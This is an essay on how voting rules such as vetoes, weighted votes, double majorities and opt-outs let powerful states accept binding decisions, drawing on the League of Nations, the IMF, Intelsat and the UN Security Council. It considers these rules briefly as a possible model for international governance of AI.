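# Vetoes, double majorities and weighted votes: how powerful states came to accept binding international decisions, and whether an AI regime could use the same rules

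## Why powerful states resist being bound by a vote

States set up international organisations by treaty to deal with shared matters such as trade, lending, disease or war. Much of what these bodies produce is advice, which members may ignore. In some of them, however, a council or assembly can take a vote whose result obliges every member, including those that voted against it, without fresh approval by each government or parliament. Such a result is a binding delegated decision. Members hand over the power once, when they join, and the body can then use it repeatedly.

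Powerful states have usually agreed to be bound by a vote only if the voting rule protected them. Five countries can each block a decision of the United Nations (UN) Security Council. The United States has enough votes to block the most important changes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble. Such protections might determine whether the United States and China, whose companies build most of the leading AI systems, would let an international body limit that technology, and whether other countries would tolerate the result.

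### Consent and sovereign equality

International law starts from consent. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A conference can adopt a treaty's text by a two-thirds vote, but a state is bound only once it ratifies the treaty (formally confirms it, often after its legislature approves) or consents in some other agreed way. Amendments also bind only the states that accept them. A party that does not join the amending agreement keeps its old obligations, so members of the same treaty can end up under different rules.

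These are defaults, and a treaty may provide otherwise, which makes binding delegated decisions possible. A state ratifies such a treaty once, and later votes under it then bind the state. The state has still consented, but to decisions whose content nobody yet knows.

*Voting rights in treaties* (Schouten, Balasubramaniam and Love, 2024) compares the voting clauses of many agreements, which vary widely. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 trade treaty, changes to the core articles needed acceptance by every party, while most other changes applied only to the parties that accepted them. An amendment to the UN Charter, by contrast, takes effect for all members once two thirds of them have adopted and ratified it, provided that all five permanent members of the Security Council are among those ratifying. The Charter can therefore be changed over the objection of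 a small country but not of the United States.

The other starting point is sovereign equality, the principle that states have the same legal standing whatever their size. In voting, it means one state, one vote, which Schouten and colleagues find to be the usual rule. Zamora (1980), in *Voting in International Economic Organizations*, describes the dispute over this rule. Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, then head of UNESCO, defended it by comparing states with citizens of a democracy, where the richest person has the same vote as the poorest. Critics replied that if people are equal, a country with many people should have more votes than a country with few. Zamora points out that this argument does not justify extra votes based on wealth or trade, which arose from the gradual recognition that some organisations would not function without them.

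### Unanimity and the League of Nations

Unanimity follows almost directly from consent and equality, since a state that can refuse every decision has given up very little by joining. Lord Robert Cecil, who spoke for Britain during the drafting of the Covenant, the League of Nations' founding treaty, held that decisions between states "must by the nature of things be unanimous" (quoted in Zamora). Article 5 of the Covenant (1919) followed this view. Each member had one vote, and a decision of the Assembly, where all members sat, or of the smaller Council needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, so an absent state could not block it. A majority could settle matters of procedure.

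The drafters did allow exceptions to unanimity. Two thirds of the Assembly could admit a new member. When the Council reported on a dispute, the votes of the disputing states did not count towards unanimity. If all the other Council members agreed, League members promised not to go to war with a party that complied with the report's recommendations. If they disagreed, each League member kept its freedom to act as it thought necessary. Zamora adds that in practice the League increasingly used procedures that let a majority decide.

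Unanimity protects every member from new obligations, but it also stops most action, because one refusal is enough to block a decision. It preserves the existing arrangement, even when that arrangement restricts a member. Under Article 8 of the League of Nations Covenant, the Council was to draw up plans to reduce armaments, which each government could adopt or decline. Once governments had adopted a limit, none could exceed it without the Council's agreement, which under Article 5 meant the agreement of every Council member present. The rule that had protected a state from new obligations would then have let any one of those members block its release from the limit.

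The power to block decisions was not always enough to persuade a powerful state to join. The United States Senate refused to approve the Treaty of Versailles, even though a seat on the League of Nations Council would have let the country stop most decisions.

### Ten states, two of them large

Suppose ten states join a body that limits some activity. Two of them carry out 40 percent of it each, and the other eight carry out 2.5 percent each. Every state has one vote, and tightening the limit takes a two-thirds majority, which means seven votes. Any seven of the small states can therefore bind both large ones, even though all eight together carry out only a fifth of the activity. The large states need two small allies to form a blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal defeats a proposal.

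Each of the standard protections changes this differently:

- A veto for each large state means that seven votes pass a proposal only if both large states are among them.
- Weighted voting by share of the activity gives each large state 40 votes in 100, more than a two-thirds rule can spare, and so a de facto veto.
- A double majority, of states and of activity, means that a proposal needs six states that together account for more than half of the activity.
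- An opt-out keeps the seven-vote rule but lets a state escape by objecting within a set time, so that if both large states object the limit covers only 20 percent of the activity.

| Rule | Can the eight small states bind both large ones? | Can one large state stop a decision alone? | Can the two large states bind the other eight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | No | Yes | No |
| One vote each, two thirds | Yes | No | No, they need five small allies |
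| Two thirds, with a veto for each large state | No | Yes | No, they need five small allies |
| Votes by share of activity, two thirds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Majority of states and majority of activity | No | No | No, they need four small allies |
| Two thirds, with an opt-out | Only if neither objects in time | No, but it can escape | No, and any small state can escape too |

Under weighted voting, the small states hold 20 percent of the votes but can never change a result, because a proposal passes when both large states want it and fails when either does not. Each large state's protection also depends on the shares of activity staying the same. If one large state grew to 60 percent of the activity and the other shrank to 20, the larger one and three small allies would have 67.5 votes, enough to bind the other large state.

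The double majority has a different gap. One large state and five small ones make six states with 52.5 percent of the activity, which is enough to bind the other large state. So this version protects the two large states together against the small ones but does little to protect them from each other, which could worry two rivals more. Raising the activity threshold above 60 percent would close the gap. Placing the two large states in a chamber of their own, a defined group whose majority can block, would also close it, because a majority of two requires both.

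Real organisations combine these devices. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) describes a seabed authority whose council needs the support of two thirds of its members and of separate chambers, and a Council of the European Union that normally needs the support of 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population. It also cites the political scientists Blake and Payton, who coded the original rules of organisations founded between 1944 and 2005 and found that about 45 percent began with majority voting, 35 percent with unanimity and 20 percent with weighted votes. That count includes only the standard rule of each organisation's main body, so it leaves out much of the variety.

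Many bodies rarely vote and instead work by consensus, meaning that a decision passes when no member formally objects. The formal voting rule still matters, because a single dissenter can force a vote and every member can work out who would win it. Powerful states can also protect themselves without changing the voting rule. Forethought notes that powerful states made sure General Assembly resolutions would not be binding, and that Western powers could accept equal votes in GATT because it was mostly a place to negotiate and was easy to leave.

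### The cost of deciding and the risk of losing

Every rule in the table fixes one problem by making another worse. Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, argue that all the major systems are unsatisfactory for this reason. A good rule has to let the group act efficiently and protect each member's interests, and nobody has found an easy way to do both.

Their analysis, which Forethought quotes at length, distinguishes two costs. Decision costs are the time, bargaining and side payments needed to get enough members to agree. Exploitation costs are what a member loses through decisions that go against it. A higher threshold raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs. In the ten-state body, a rule that requires *k* votes allows up to 10 − *k* states to be outvoted and any 11 − *k* states to block a decision. If six votes are required, up to four states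 can be outvoted and any five can block. If all ten are required, no state can be outvoted because any one of them can block.

An invented example shows both dangers. Suppose each of eight small states gains 5 from a tighter limit and each of two large states loses 40. The limit passes by eight votes to two, even though the total loss is 80 and the total gain only 40. Now suppose each small state gains 15 instead. The total gain of 120 exceeds the loss of 80, but if the large states have a veto, the limit fails unless the small states pay them to accept it. Each small state could pay 10, enough to cover the large states' losses, and still keep 5. But such payments are hard to arrange, and a state with a veto has an incentive to ask for more than its loss, or to ask for payment even when it would gain from the limit.

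When every state has one vote, a supermajority (a required share above one half) does little to protect a large state, because small states can still outvote it. Raising the threshold from six votes to eight makes a decision harder to reach, but the eight small states can still impose it. Posner and Sykes expect differences among members to matter a great deal. They predict that similar states will accept weaker voting rules, and that organisations of only rich states will have weaker rules than mixed ones. Blake and Payton's data fit the general idea in one respect, since security organisations tend towards unanimity and losing a vote on security can do a state serious harm.

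A powerful state also compares any loss with what it could do by leaving or ignoring the body. *Optimal voting rules for international organizations* (2022) models this problem as repeated dealings among unequal countries with no outside enforcer. The rules have to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by following them than by breaking them. Small states may therefore have their own reason to give up some equality, because a unanimous vote of the eight small states is worth little to them if the two large states carry on as before.

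Weak states also risk exploitation, and they usually have no attractive alternative to joining. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans suggest that they join when they get the right to leave freely as insurance. Among organisations created between 1945 and 2014, exit clauses are more common where members decide by majority or weighted vote than where they decide unanimously. This correlation fits the insurance explanation but cannot show who asked for the clauses.

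Posner and Sykes argue that the root problem is the intellectual one of design, and that it is a mistake to blame great powers or weak international law. They suggest quadratic voting, in which members buy votes at a price that rises with the square of the number bought, but concede that it may be too unusual to adopt soon. The ten-state example gives them some support, since every rule in it has a defect that goodwill can't remove. It is less clear that a state with a good outside option would accept a better design if someone found one.

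### Two senses of legitimacy

A rule that satisfies powerful states can still look like domination to everyone else. A rule seen this way is usually said to lack legitimacy, a word with two senses. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if states or publics believe it has that right. Arguments about fairness are relevant to the first sense, while attitudes and conduct are evidence of legitimacy in the second.

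Some writers favour double majorities on both grounds. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (2000) recommends voting by "count and account", which requires a majority of members and a majority of total weight. Its argument is partly that a voting method symbolizes how a group is ordered, and that those who must carry out a decision need to find that symbol appropriate. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2006) goes further and supports letting the General Assembly make binding law when the states in favour form a majority by number, by population and by financial contributions. Both proposals rest as much on predictions about what people will find appropriate as on claims about what is right, and surveys of diplomats can test some of those predictions.

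Zamora argues that members are unlikely to observe even generally accepted rules if they think an organisation applies them arbitrarily and without proper voting safeguards. But states sometimes accept voting rules they oppose. When governments designed the International Fund for Agricultural Development in 1976, developing countries failed to get one state, one vote. They jointly declared that they would go on fighting for it in every international forum, but still joined the fund.

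### How to tell whether a rule caused acceptance

A powerful state that joins a body where it has a veto may have joined for some other reason, such as the money on offer or the body's narrow powers. Negotiating records are the most direct check, because they can show whether and when the state demanded the veto and what it was prepared to trade for it.

The International Trade Organization was planned in the 1940s but never created. Forethought attributes its failure to the lack of votes weighted in favour of Western powers, but *Designing The Multilateral Trading System* (Kaya, 2016) traces a more complicated drafting history. American designers began with equal votes. They proposed weighted votes on the IMF model when the talks turned against their priorities, especially on balance-of-payments questions, and returned to equal votes once the draft contained what they wanted. For these negotiators,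 the voting rule and the content of the treaty were partly substitutes, because a state that has already secured the text it wants has less to fear from later votes.

Negotiators do not make the final decision, so ratification debates are also evidence. If legislators who were inclined to refuse cited the veto or the weighted votes as their reason for agreeing, the rule probably helped persuade them. If they hardly mentioned it, the case that it mattered is weak, whatever the diplomats believed. Even better evidence can come from a state that rejects a treaty without such a protection but accepts nearly the same treaty with it. This is close to an experiment, although the two versions usually differ in other ways too.

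The most useful evidence from later behaviour would be a case in which a powerful state opposed a decision, was outvoted and carried it out anyway. Such cases are scarce, partly because bodies that work by consensus seldom put a large member in the minority. It is easier to find a state drifting away from a body, which can happen even when that state has the power to block decisions. Goldstein and Sykes describe an informal American exit from the World Trade Organization, GATT's successor, under President Trump, after two decades of frustration in both parties. They blame the reliance on consensus, the requirement to accept all the agreements as a package, and an appeals body whose rulings became precedent. Consensus had let the United States block new rules it disliked, but it also let every other member block the changes the United States wanted.

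## Weighted votes at the International Monetary Fund and Intelsat, 1944–1978

At the IMF, unlike at the World Trade Organization, the United States became the only member able to block decisions alone. Forty-four governments negotiated the Fund's treaty, the Articles of Agreement, at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944. The Fund lends from a common pool that its members pay into.

### Votes built from money

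Each member has a quota, which determines what it pays in and how much it can borrow. The original formula gave every member 250 basic votes, plus one vote for each $100,000 of quota. When Joseph Gold, the Fund's chief lawyer, described the system in *Legal Technique in the Creation of a New International Reserve Asset* (1969), quotas ran from $3 million to $5.16 billion. The smallest member had 280 votes and the United States had 51,850. The American quota was 1,720 times the smallest one, but the United States had only about 185 times as many votes.

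That difference came from a compromise. Woodward (2007), in *IMF Voting Reform*, describes two factions at Bretton Woods, one that wanted one vote per member and one that wanted votes based purely on economic size. The outcome was, as Woodward says, "rather unequal", since the basic votes mattered only to the smallest countries. The argument for tying votes to money was that the countries supplying most of it should control how the Fund used it. Leech (2002), in *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*, says the argument for basic votes was partly that allocating votes strictly by quota would have made the Fund look too much like a business corporation and might have given a few members too much control.

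Members' votes depended on their financial quotas, and the quotas were set to fit a political view of how the wartime allies should rank. In 1943 Harry Dexter White, the chief American negotiator, told the economist Raymond Mikesell that the formula should give the United States about $2.9 billion, Britain half that, the Soviet Union slightly less than Britain, and China somewhat less again. Mikesell found a formula that fitted. He later recalled, in a passage that Woodward quotes, that delegates who asked where the figures came from were given a "rambling twenty-minute seminar" that did not reveal their source.

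### What Congress heard in 1945

White testified on the agreement before the banking committee of the House of Representatives in March 1945. Federal Reserve staff summarised his testimony in *Hearings on Bretton Woods Enabling Legislation Before House Banking and Currency Committee* (1945). He said that changes in quotas needed four fifths of the votes, which in effect gave the United States a veto over them, and that Congress would have the final say on any change in the American quota. He also pointed to rules that added votes for members whose currency others borrowed and took votes from the borrowers.

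White had said on 9 March, according to the staff's summary, that the American delegation got the kind of provisions it wanted nine times out of ten, and that the United States had more to gain than any other country. The House approved membership in June by 345 votes to 18. The *Bretton Woods Agreements Act* (1945) authorised the President to join, but barred the executive from agreeing to a new American quota or an amendment of the Articles unless Congress passed a law. The American veto at the Fund therefore gave Congress a veto too, at least over the questions it cared about most.

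It is harder to say whether the voting rule won anyone over. White mentioned it, which suggests the administration expected it to help. But the representatives whose questions appear in the two summaries asked about other things, such as the risk of losses, whether the United States would have to pay in more, and how the Fund would distribute profits. White also spent far longer on the economic chaos of the 1930s than on votes. On this evidence, the veto removed a possible objection, and the case for joining rested on the promise of stable exchange rates and more trade.

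### How the basic votes shrank

Basic votes made up 11.3 percent of the total at the start. Their share first rose to a little over 14 percent in 1956, because new members joined while quotas changed little. After that, repeated quota increases added quota votes, while each member's basic votes stayed at 250. By 1999 basic votes made up only 2.1 percent of the total, even though the Fund had about four times as many members as at the start. According to Leech, they fell from 21.7 percent of Mexico's votes in 1946 to 0.96 percent in 1999, and from 10 percent of Belgium's to 0.77 percent.

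The basic votes conceded in 1944 became a smaller share of the total as quotas grew, so no government had to propose abolishing them. Members raised this erosion in the quota review of 1983, but Woodward finds that major developed countries resisted a remedy for more than two decades. By 2007 sub-Saharan Africa as a whole had 4.6 percent of the votes, less than France or Britain alone. The reform of 2008 raised basic votes and, in the text laid before the Australian Parliament, set them at 5.502 percent of the total, so that later quota increases could not reduce their share again. The original drafters could have done the same by defining basic votes as a share of the total instead of a fixed number.

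### Which decisions need which majority

The Fund has two voting bodies, both of which use weighted votes. Every member has a governor on the Board of Governors, which decides the largest questions. A smaller Executive Board, with 20 directors in the 1970s and 24 by 1999, runs the institution from day to day. The table draws on the IMF's *Special Voting Majorities for Selected Financial Decisions* (2016) and Gold's *A Report on Certain Recent Legal Developments in the International Monetary Fund* (1976). Special drawing rights (SDRs), which appear in the table, are a reserve asset that the Fund creates and distributes to members, who can exchange them for other members' currencies.

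| Majority | Decisions that need it |
|---|---|
| More than half of the votes cast | Anything the Articles do not single out, including most loans and the principles for supervising members' exchange rates |
| 70 percent of all votes | Charges on loans, the interest rate on SDRs, the method of valuing SDRs, postponing a repayment, suspending a member's voting rights |
| 85 percent of all votes | Changing quotas, issuing SDRs, selling the Fund's gold, changing the principle by which it values SDRs, changing the number of elected directors |
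| 85 percent of all votes and a majority of governors | Forcing a member to leave |
| 85 percent of all votes and three fifths of members | Amending the Articles |

The threshold in the first row is a share of votes cast, so abstaining has no effect on the result. In the other rows it is a share of total voting power, so abstaining has the same effect as voting no. This makes it considerably easier for a large member to block a proposal without being seen to oppose it.

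Amendments require a double majority. Once enough members have accepted an amendment, it binds all of them, including those that refused. In 1976 the Fund had 128 members and 77 had to accept an amendment, so any 52 could block one however few votes they held. Small countries had this protection from the beginning, but it only lets them block changes, and they have mostly wanted to make them.

The IMF's *Articles of Agreement* (2020) require every member's agreement before an amendment can remove any of three protections: a member's right to leave the Fund, the rule that its quota cannot change without its consent, and the rule that only it can propose a new fixed value for its currency. So although the United States accepted binding votes on much of the Fund's business, other members could not vote to make it contribute more money.

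### How 85 percent replaced 80

When the Fund opened, the highest majority it required for quota changes was four fifths of the votes. The First Amendment of the Articles, which took effect in July 1969 and created SDRs, introduced the 85 percent rule. Gold puts the American share of the votes in the late 1960s at about 22 percent, enough to block a decision under an 80 percent rule. The United States therefore did not need a higher threshold to keep its veto, although that is a common explanation for the change and Leech gives it in a footnote.

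The six members of the European Economic Community, or Common Market (France, West Germany, Italy and the three Benelux countries), did need the 85 percent majority to have a veto. They had grown much richer since Bretton Woods and held about 16 percent of the votes, which was enough to block a decision under an 85 percent rule if they voted together, but not under an 80 percent rule. Gold writes that the negotiators chose the new majority to give the Common Market influence comparable to that of the United States, as part of a broader compromise over SDRs. Time reported during the talks that the French had demanded a veto for the Common Market, that all the European countries backed them, and that the United States had withdrawn its earlier objections.

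France had won the voting rule it asked for, which was meant to make the decision on SDRs acceptable, but it then refused to sign the communiqué. It thought SDRs had become too much like money and might help the United States to go on running deficits. The new threshold covered quota changes as well as SDRs (New Zealand Legislation, 1968), so the Europeans gained a say over how their own share would grow.

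The second step did protect the United States. In the mid-1970s members were negotiating both a revision of the Articles, after the collapse of fixed exchange rates, and new quotas that would double the share of the major oil exporters. That increase had to come out of the industrial countries' share. Gold reports that the industrial countries' combined share of the votes fell from 57.74 to 55.09 percent, while the oil exporters' share rose from 5.49 to 9.90 percent.

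The new quotas cut the United States' share of the votes from 20.75 percent to 19.96 percent. Amendments to the Articles still needed only 80 percent, and the other members together would have had 80.04 percent, so the United States would have narrowly lost its veto. Gold reports that the United States accepted the lower share on the understanding that every 80 percent requirement would rise to 85 percent. The Second Amendment, which took effect in April 1978, made this change. It also reduced the special majorities to two, 70 and 85 percent, with one exception, and greatly increased the number of decisions that needed one.

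This is unusually direct evidence of how much a powerful state valued a voting rule. The United States gave up votes, and some financial weight, in return for a threshold that preserved its veto. It could also lose more votes later and still keep the veto, as long as it held more than 15 percent of the total. In 2025 it held 16.49 percent. Small countries' basic votes were losing weight over the same decades, but nobody changed a rule to compensate them until 2008. Unlike the United States, which could withhold its agreement to the new quotas, these countries had no comparable leverage.

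### Votes are not the same as voting power

John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation, doubted that special majorities would serve the United States. In a speech to the House of Lords in May 1943 and a letter two months later, he argued that an 80 percent rule would limit American power to make changes as much as it strengthened American power to block them. Gold-producing countries, for example, might be able to stop the United States from changing the gold value of the dollar. Britain preferred simple majorities, but the United States prevailed.

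To illustrate Keynes's point, suppose member A has 50 votes, B has 49 and C has 1. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures a member's voting power by counting the possible groups of supporters in which that member could defeat a proposal by changing sides.

| In favour | Votes | Members that could defeat it, threshold 51 | Members that could defeat it, threshold 85 |
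|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 99 | A, B | A, B |
| A and C | 51 | A, C | Does not pass |
| B and C | 50 | Does not pass | Does not pass |
| A, B and C | 100 | A | A, B |

No member can pass anything alone. At a threshold of 51, A is decisive three times and B and C once each, so A has 3/5 of the power and the others have 1/5 each. B has 49 times as many votes as C but no more power, because each can help pass a measure only by voting with A. At a threshold of 85, A and B are each decisive twice and C never is, so A and B each have half the power and C has none.

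A member's Banzhaf index is the number of groups in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of that number over all members.

Raising the threshold did not help A in this example. A already had a veto at 51, since B and C have only 50 votes between them. At 85 it still has the veto but can no longer win with C alone, so B can hold out for better terms. The sociologist James Coleman proposed two further measures that separate these effects. The power to prevent action is the share of successful groups that a member could defeat by leaving, and for A this is 1 at both thresholds. The power to initiate action is the share of unsuccessful groups that a member could make successful by joining. For A this falls from 3/5 to 1/3, counting the case in which nobody is in favour.

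Leech applied these measures to the Fund as it stood in 1999, when the Board of Governors had 178 members and the United States had 17.55 percent of the votes. At a simple majority, the United States had 25.40 percent of the voting power, while Japan had 6.30 percent of the votes and 5.55 percent of the power. The United States' share of power exceeded its share of votes because the other votes were scattered among many countries, which made its single large block decisive in many combinations. At an 85 percent majority, the index was 3.573 percent for the United States and 3.565 percent for Japan.

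The next table gives Leech's Coleman measures for the same body. The second column is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes that would pass a proposal.

| Threshold | Combinations that pass | US power to prevent | US power to initiate | Japan's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 50 percent | 76.4 percent | 76.4 percent | 16.7 percent |
| 60 percent | 21.9 percent | 98.3 percent | 27.6 percent | 41.1 percent |
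| 70 percent | 3.2 percent | 99.99 percent | 3.3 percent | 79.4 percent |
| 85 percent | 0.001 percent | 100 percent | 0.001 percent | 99.8 percent |

When the threshold rises from a simple majority to 85 percent, the United States' already strong power to block decisions becomes certain, but it loses almost all of its power to get them passed. Leech concludes that Keynes was right, and recommends that the Fund take every decision by simple majority and that the United States support the change in its own interest.

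The recommendation assumes that every combination of votes is equally likely, which is questionable. If 178 countries voted by tossing coins, 85 percent of the votes would almost never fall on the same side. But governments bargain before they vote, and proposals that reach the Board usually have wide support. When nearly everyone else is in favour, the United States can block a decision that needs 85 percent of the votes on its own, while Japan, with 6 percent, can't. Their voting power indices are nearly equal at that threshold, which hides the one difference the American negotiators cared about. A country that mainly fears being outvoted may reasonably prefer a sure veto to a better chance of winning. Leech responds to critics of such indices that they are a tool for designing institutions and do not predict behaviour. That is fair, but it weakens the claim that the United States misjudged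 its interests.

Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, looks for the threshold at which IMF members' voting power would most closely match their votes. Based on the 2025 votes of 191 members, the United States has 16.49 percent of the votes, 23.26 percent of the power at a simple majority and 2.91 percent at an 85 percent threshold. China has 6.08 percent of the votes, 5.49 percent of the power at a simple majority and also 2.91 percent at 85 percent. Petróczy computed the index for every member at each threshold from 50 to 87 percent. Two measures of the total gap between votes and power were smallest at 58 percent, where the United States would have 16.94 percent of the power. A third measure, based on the member whose power is most out of line with its votes, was smallest at 60 percent.

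About 26 percent of combinations would pass at a 58 percent threshold, so the Fund could also act more easily than it can at 85 percent. However, Petróczy treats the existing vote shares as the intended distribution, which many developing countries dispute. The proposal would also end the United States' veto, since blocking a decision would take more than 42 percent of the votes. A designer who wanted to keep the 58 percent threshold and satisfy the United States would have to add a separate veto, which would restore the imbalance that the lower threshold was meant to remove.

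### If the board seldom votes

The Executive Board avoids formal votes and normally discusses a matter until it reaches consensus, so American influence may depend little on vote shares. The political scientist Randall Stone developed this argument in *Controlling Institutions* (2011). In Stone's account, the IMF follows its formal rules in ordinary times. When the United States has an urgent interest, such as a loan to an important ally in a crisis, it bypasses them through its access to the Fund's management and staff. Other countries tolerate this as long as it stays exceptional, because they want the United States to remain committed to the institution. Stone also suggests that the leading state accepts fewer formal votes than it could demand because it can use this informal influence when it needs to.

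Leech replies that the formal count still matters under consensus, because the distribution of votes sets the terms on which members bargain. Some evidence supports this. The economist Ariel Buira, whom Woodward quotes, writes that special majorities have been used to block quota increases, SDR issues and gold sales that members with more than half the votes supported. Buira adds that the requirement has discouraged even the discussion of difficult issues, an effect that voting records would not show.

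The negotiations of 1968 and 1976 are stronger evidence that formal votes mattered to governments. France pressed for a threshold that would let the Common Market block decisions, and the United States would not accept a lower share of the votes without a new threshold. Both governments had skilled officials and access to every informal channel, yet they used scarce bargaining power to secure formal voting rules.

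Stone's argument is stronger for lending, where decisions need only a simple majority and the United States has no formal veto. If it usually gets its way on a particular loan, its votes cannot fully explain why. The two accounts are compatible if they are applied to different decisions. The 85 percent rule lets the United States block changes to quotas, gold and the Articles, while informal influence matters more in routine decisions about who borrows and on what terms.

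Small countries gain least from either. Most of them share an executive director, who must cast the group's votes as a block. In 1999 Italy had 3.3 percent of the votes, but the Italian director cast 4.27 percent on behalf of a group of Mediterranean countries. Woodward cites a calculation that 41 countries, more than a fifth of the membership, had no voting power at all on the Executive Board, because one or more larger members could always decide their group's position without them. They still had a governor and their basic votes, which gave them some weight on the Board of Governors.

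### Intelsat and a majority shareholder

Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites, took weighted voting much further. Some recent plans for AI use it as a model. An interim agreement of August 1964 gave participants votes in proportion to their investment. The United States, represented by Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorized in 1962, began with 61 percent of the votes. Western European countries together had 30.5 percent, and Australia, Canada and Japan had the remaining 8.5 percent.

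A special majority gave the largest member a veto at the IMF, but at Intelsat it protected the other members. The United States could already pass ordinary Intelsat decisions alone and block any decision. On major questions, such as the type of satellite, budgets and charges, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 points. The United States held 61 percent of the votes, so it needed 73.5 percent to pass a decision. Australia, Canada and Japan could supply only 8.5 points, so it also needed some European support. If some of these questions remained undecided for 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, which the United States could reach with the votes of those three countries alone.

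Countries that joined later could take up to 17 percent of the shares. Existing members' shares would shrink in proportion, but the United States would still have 50.6 percent. Its partners accepted these terms when only the United States could offer a working commercial system and the rockets to launch it. They also accepted them for a limited period, because the interim agreement provided for talks on permanent arrangements, which began in 1969.

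The permanent agreements, concluded in 1971 and in force from 1973, ended American control. Each country's investment share, and its votes with it, now depended on how much it used the satellites. No member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the Board of Governors, whatever its share. An important decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, however many votes those three held. With 40 percent, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second, so it no longer had a veto of its own. As other countries used the system more, the American share fell to about a quarter by the end of the 1970s, too little to block even the first route alone.

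In the same decade, the United States defended its veto at the IMF and gave it up at Intelsat. The difference is probably due largely to what each body could decide. An IMF decision could change the rules for the world's currencies and the use of a very large pool of American money, while a bad decision at Intelsat could cost Comsat money or send a contract to a European manufacturer. By 1971 Intelsat's interim terms had also achieved much of their purpose, since the network existed and its standards were largely American. Besides, the United States had agreed in 1964 to reopen the question, and partners that had accepted a junior position for a few years would have been hard to keep in one permanently.

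The Soviet Union stayed out of both bodies. It took part at Bretton Woods but never joined the Fund. White had in mind a Soviet quota slightly less than half the American one, which would have been under 15 percent of the total, too little to block a decision alone under a four-fifths rule. The Soviet Union also had other reasons to stay out, including the economic information that members had to disclose and worsening relations after the war. In Intelsat, its modest international telephone traffic would have given it very few votes. In 1971 it and its allies founded a rival network, Intersputnik, in which every member had one vote.

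## The Security Council veto, 1944–1965

The Soviet Union stayed out of the IMF and Intelsat, but it helped to found the United Nations, where its vote did not depend on money and no majority could order action against it. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise the use of force, and its decisions can bind every UN member. Britain, China, France, the Soviet Union and the United States took permanent seats, each with a veto. None of them objected to a veto over the use of force. From September 1944 to June 1945, they argued about whether the veto should also cover disputes involving the state that cast it, and whether one state could stop the Council from discussing a matter.

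### The deadlock at Dumbarton Oaks

American, British and Soviet officials began drafting a plan for the UN in August 1944 at Dumbarton Oaks in Washington. A month later Edward Stettinius, who led the American team, reported five unsettled questions in the *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt* (1944). The hardest was whether a permanent member could vote on a dispute to which it was a party. Because the permanent members had to be unanimous, any of them that could vote could also block a decision. Britain said that no party to a dispute should vote on it. The United States first suggested an unspecified special procedure, then moved close to the British view. The Soviet Union wanted permanent members to vote in every case and to be able to veto anything except procedural decisions. This veto would also cover whether the Council could consider a dispute.

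The British position resembled the old League rule, under which the votes of disputing states did not count towards unanimity. The Soviet Union had reason to dislike that rule, because the League had expelled it after it invaded Finland in 1939, and the accused member had no vote on its own expulsion. Yet a few years before the invasion, Soviet diplomats had proposed that three quarters of the League Council should be able to order sanctions against an aggressor, as Geoffrey Roberts recounts in *A League of Their Own*. The Soviet government seems to have become attached to unanimity at least partly because of its expulsion.

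President Roosevelt explained the American position to Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador. According to *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)*, Roosevelt said that American husbands and wives in trouble could state their case but never vote on it. He warned that the Senate would resist the Soviet proposal, though it could probably be persuaded to accept the quick use of force. In *Marshal Stalin to President Roosevelt*, Stalin (1944) replied that the leading powers must be unanimous on all questions, including those that directly concerned one of them. He added that the Soviet Union could not ignore the "absurd prejudices" that others held against it. Stettinius recommended adjourning the talks and seeking a compromise at a higher level.

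### The Yalta formula

Roosevelt proposed a compromise in December 1944. Stalin refused it. Roberts writes that Stalin feared small states would use any exception to the veto to set the great powers against one another. Stettinius presented the compromise again on 6 February 1945 at Yalta in Crimea, where Roosevelt, Stalin and Churchill were meeting.

The formula gave each of the Council's eleven members one vote. Any seven could decide a procedural matter. All other decisions needed seven votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members", but a party to a dispute had to abstain from decisions on settling it peacefully. The formula later became Article 27 of the UN Charter.

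| Question before the Council | Could a permanent member veto it? | Could it still do so as a party to the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure, such as the agenda or an adjournment | No | No |
| Peaceful settlement, such as recommending terms to the parties | Yes | No, it had to abstain |
| Sanctions or military action | Yes | Yes |
| Admitting a member or recommending a Secretary-General | Yes | Does not arise |

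Churchill explained the effect with an example, recorded in the American minutes reproduced in *Malta & Crimea Conferences (ARGONAUT)*. If China asked for the return of Hong Kong, neither China nor Britain could vote on how to settle the matter, but Britain could veto any action to compel it. Stalin doubted that China would be satisfied with stating its opinion, since it would want a decision. He said the Soviet Union cared about voting because it was "interested in the decisions, not in the discussions". He also recalled how Britain and France had mobilised world opinion against the Soviet Union in 1939.

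The next day the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accepted the formula because, he said, it fully guaranteed the unity of the great powers in keeping the peace (Bohlen 1945, *Bohlen Minutes*). He then asked for UN membership for two or three Soviet republics. The final protocol committed Britain and the United States to support two, Ukraine and White Russia (now Belarus) (The National Archives, *Yalta Conference*).

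Some historians therefore think Stalin accepted the formula as part of a trade, while others think he misunderstood it and believed the Soviet Union could still veto discussion. Roberts finds it more likely that Stalin cared more about good relations with the other two leaders than about the risk of hostile speeches. The formula had hardly changed since Stalin rejected it in December, so the wording alone cannot explain why he changed his mind.

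### What the other members would be accepting

Article 25 of the Charter commits all UN members to "accept and carry out" the Council's decisions. Many of the Council's actions under Chapter VI, on peaceful settlement, are only recommendations. Under Chapter VII, on threats to the peace, it can issue orders, such as an embargo. The UN had 51 original members and the Council had eleven seats, so an order could bind forty states that had no vote on it.

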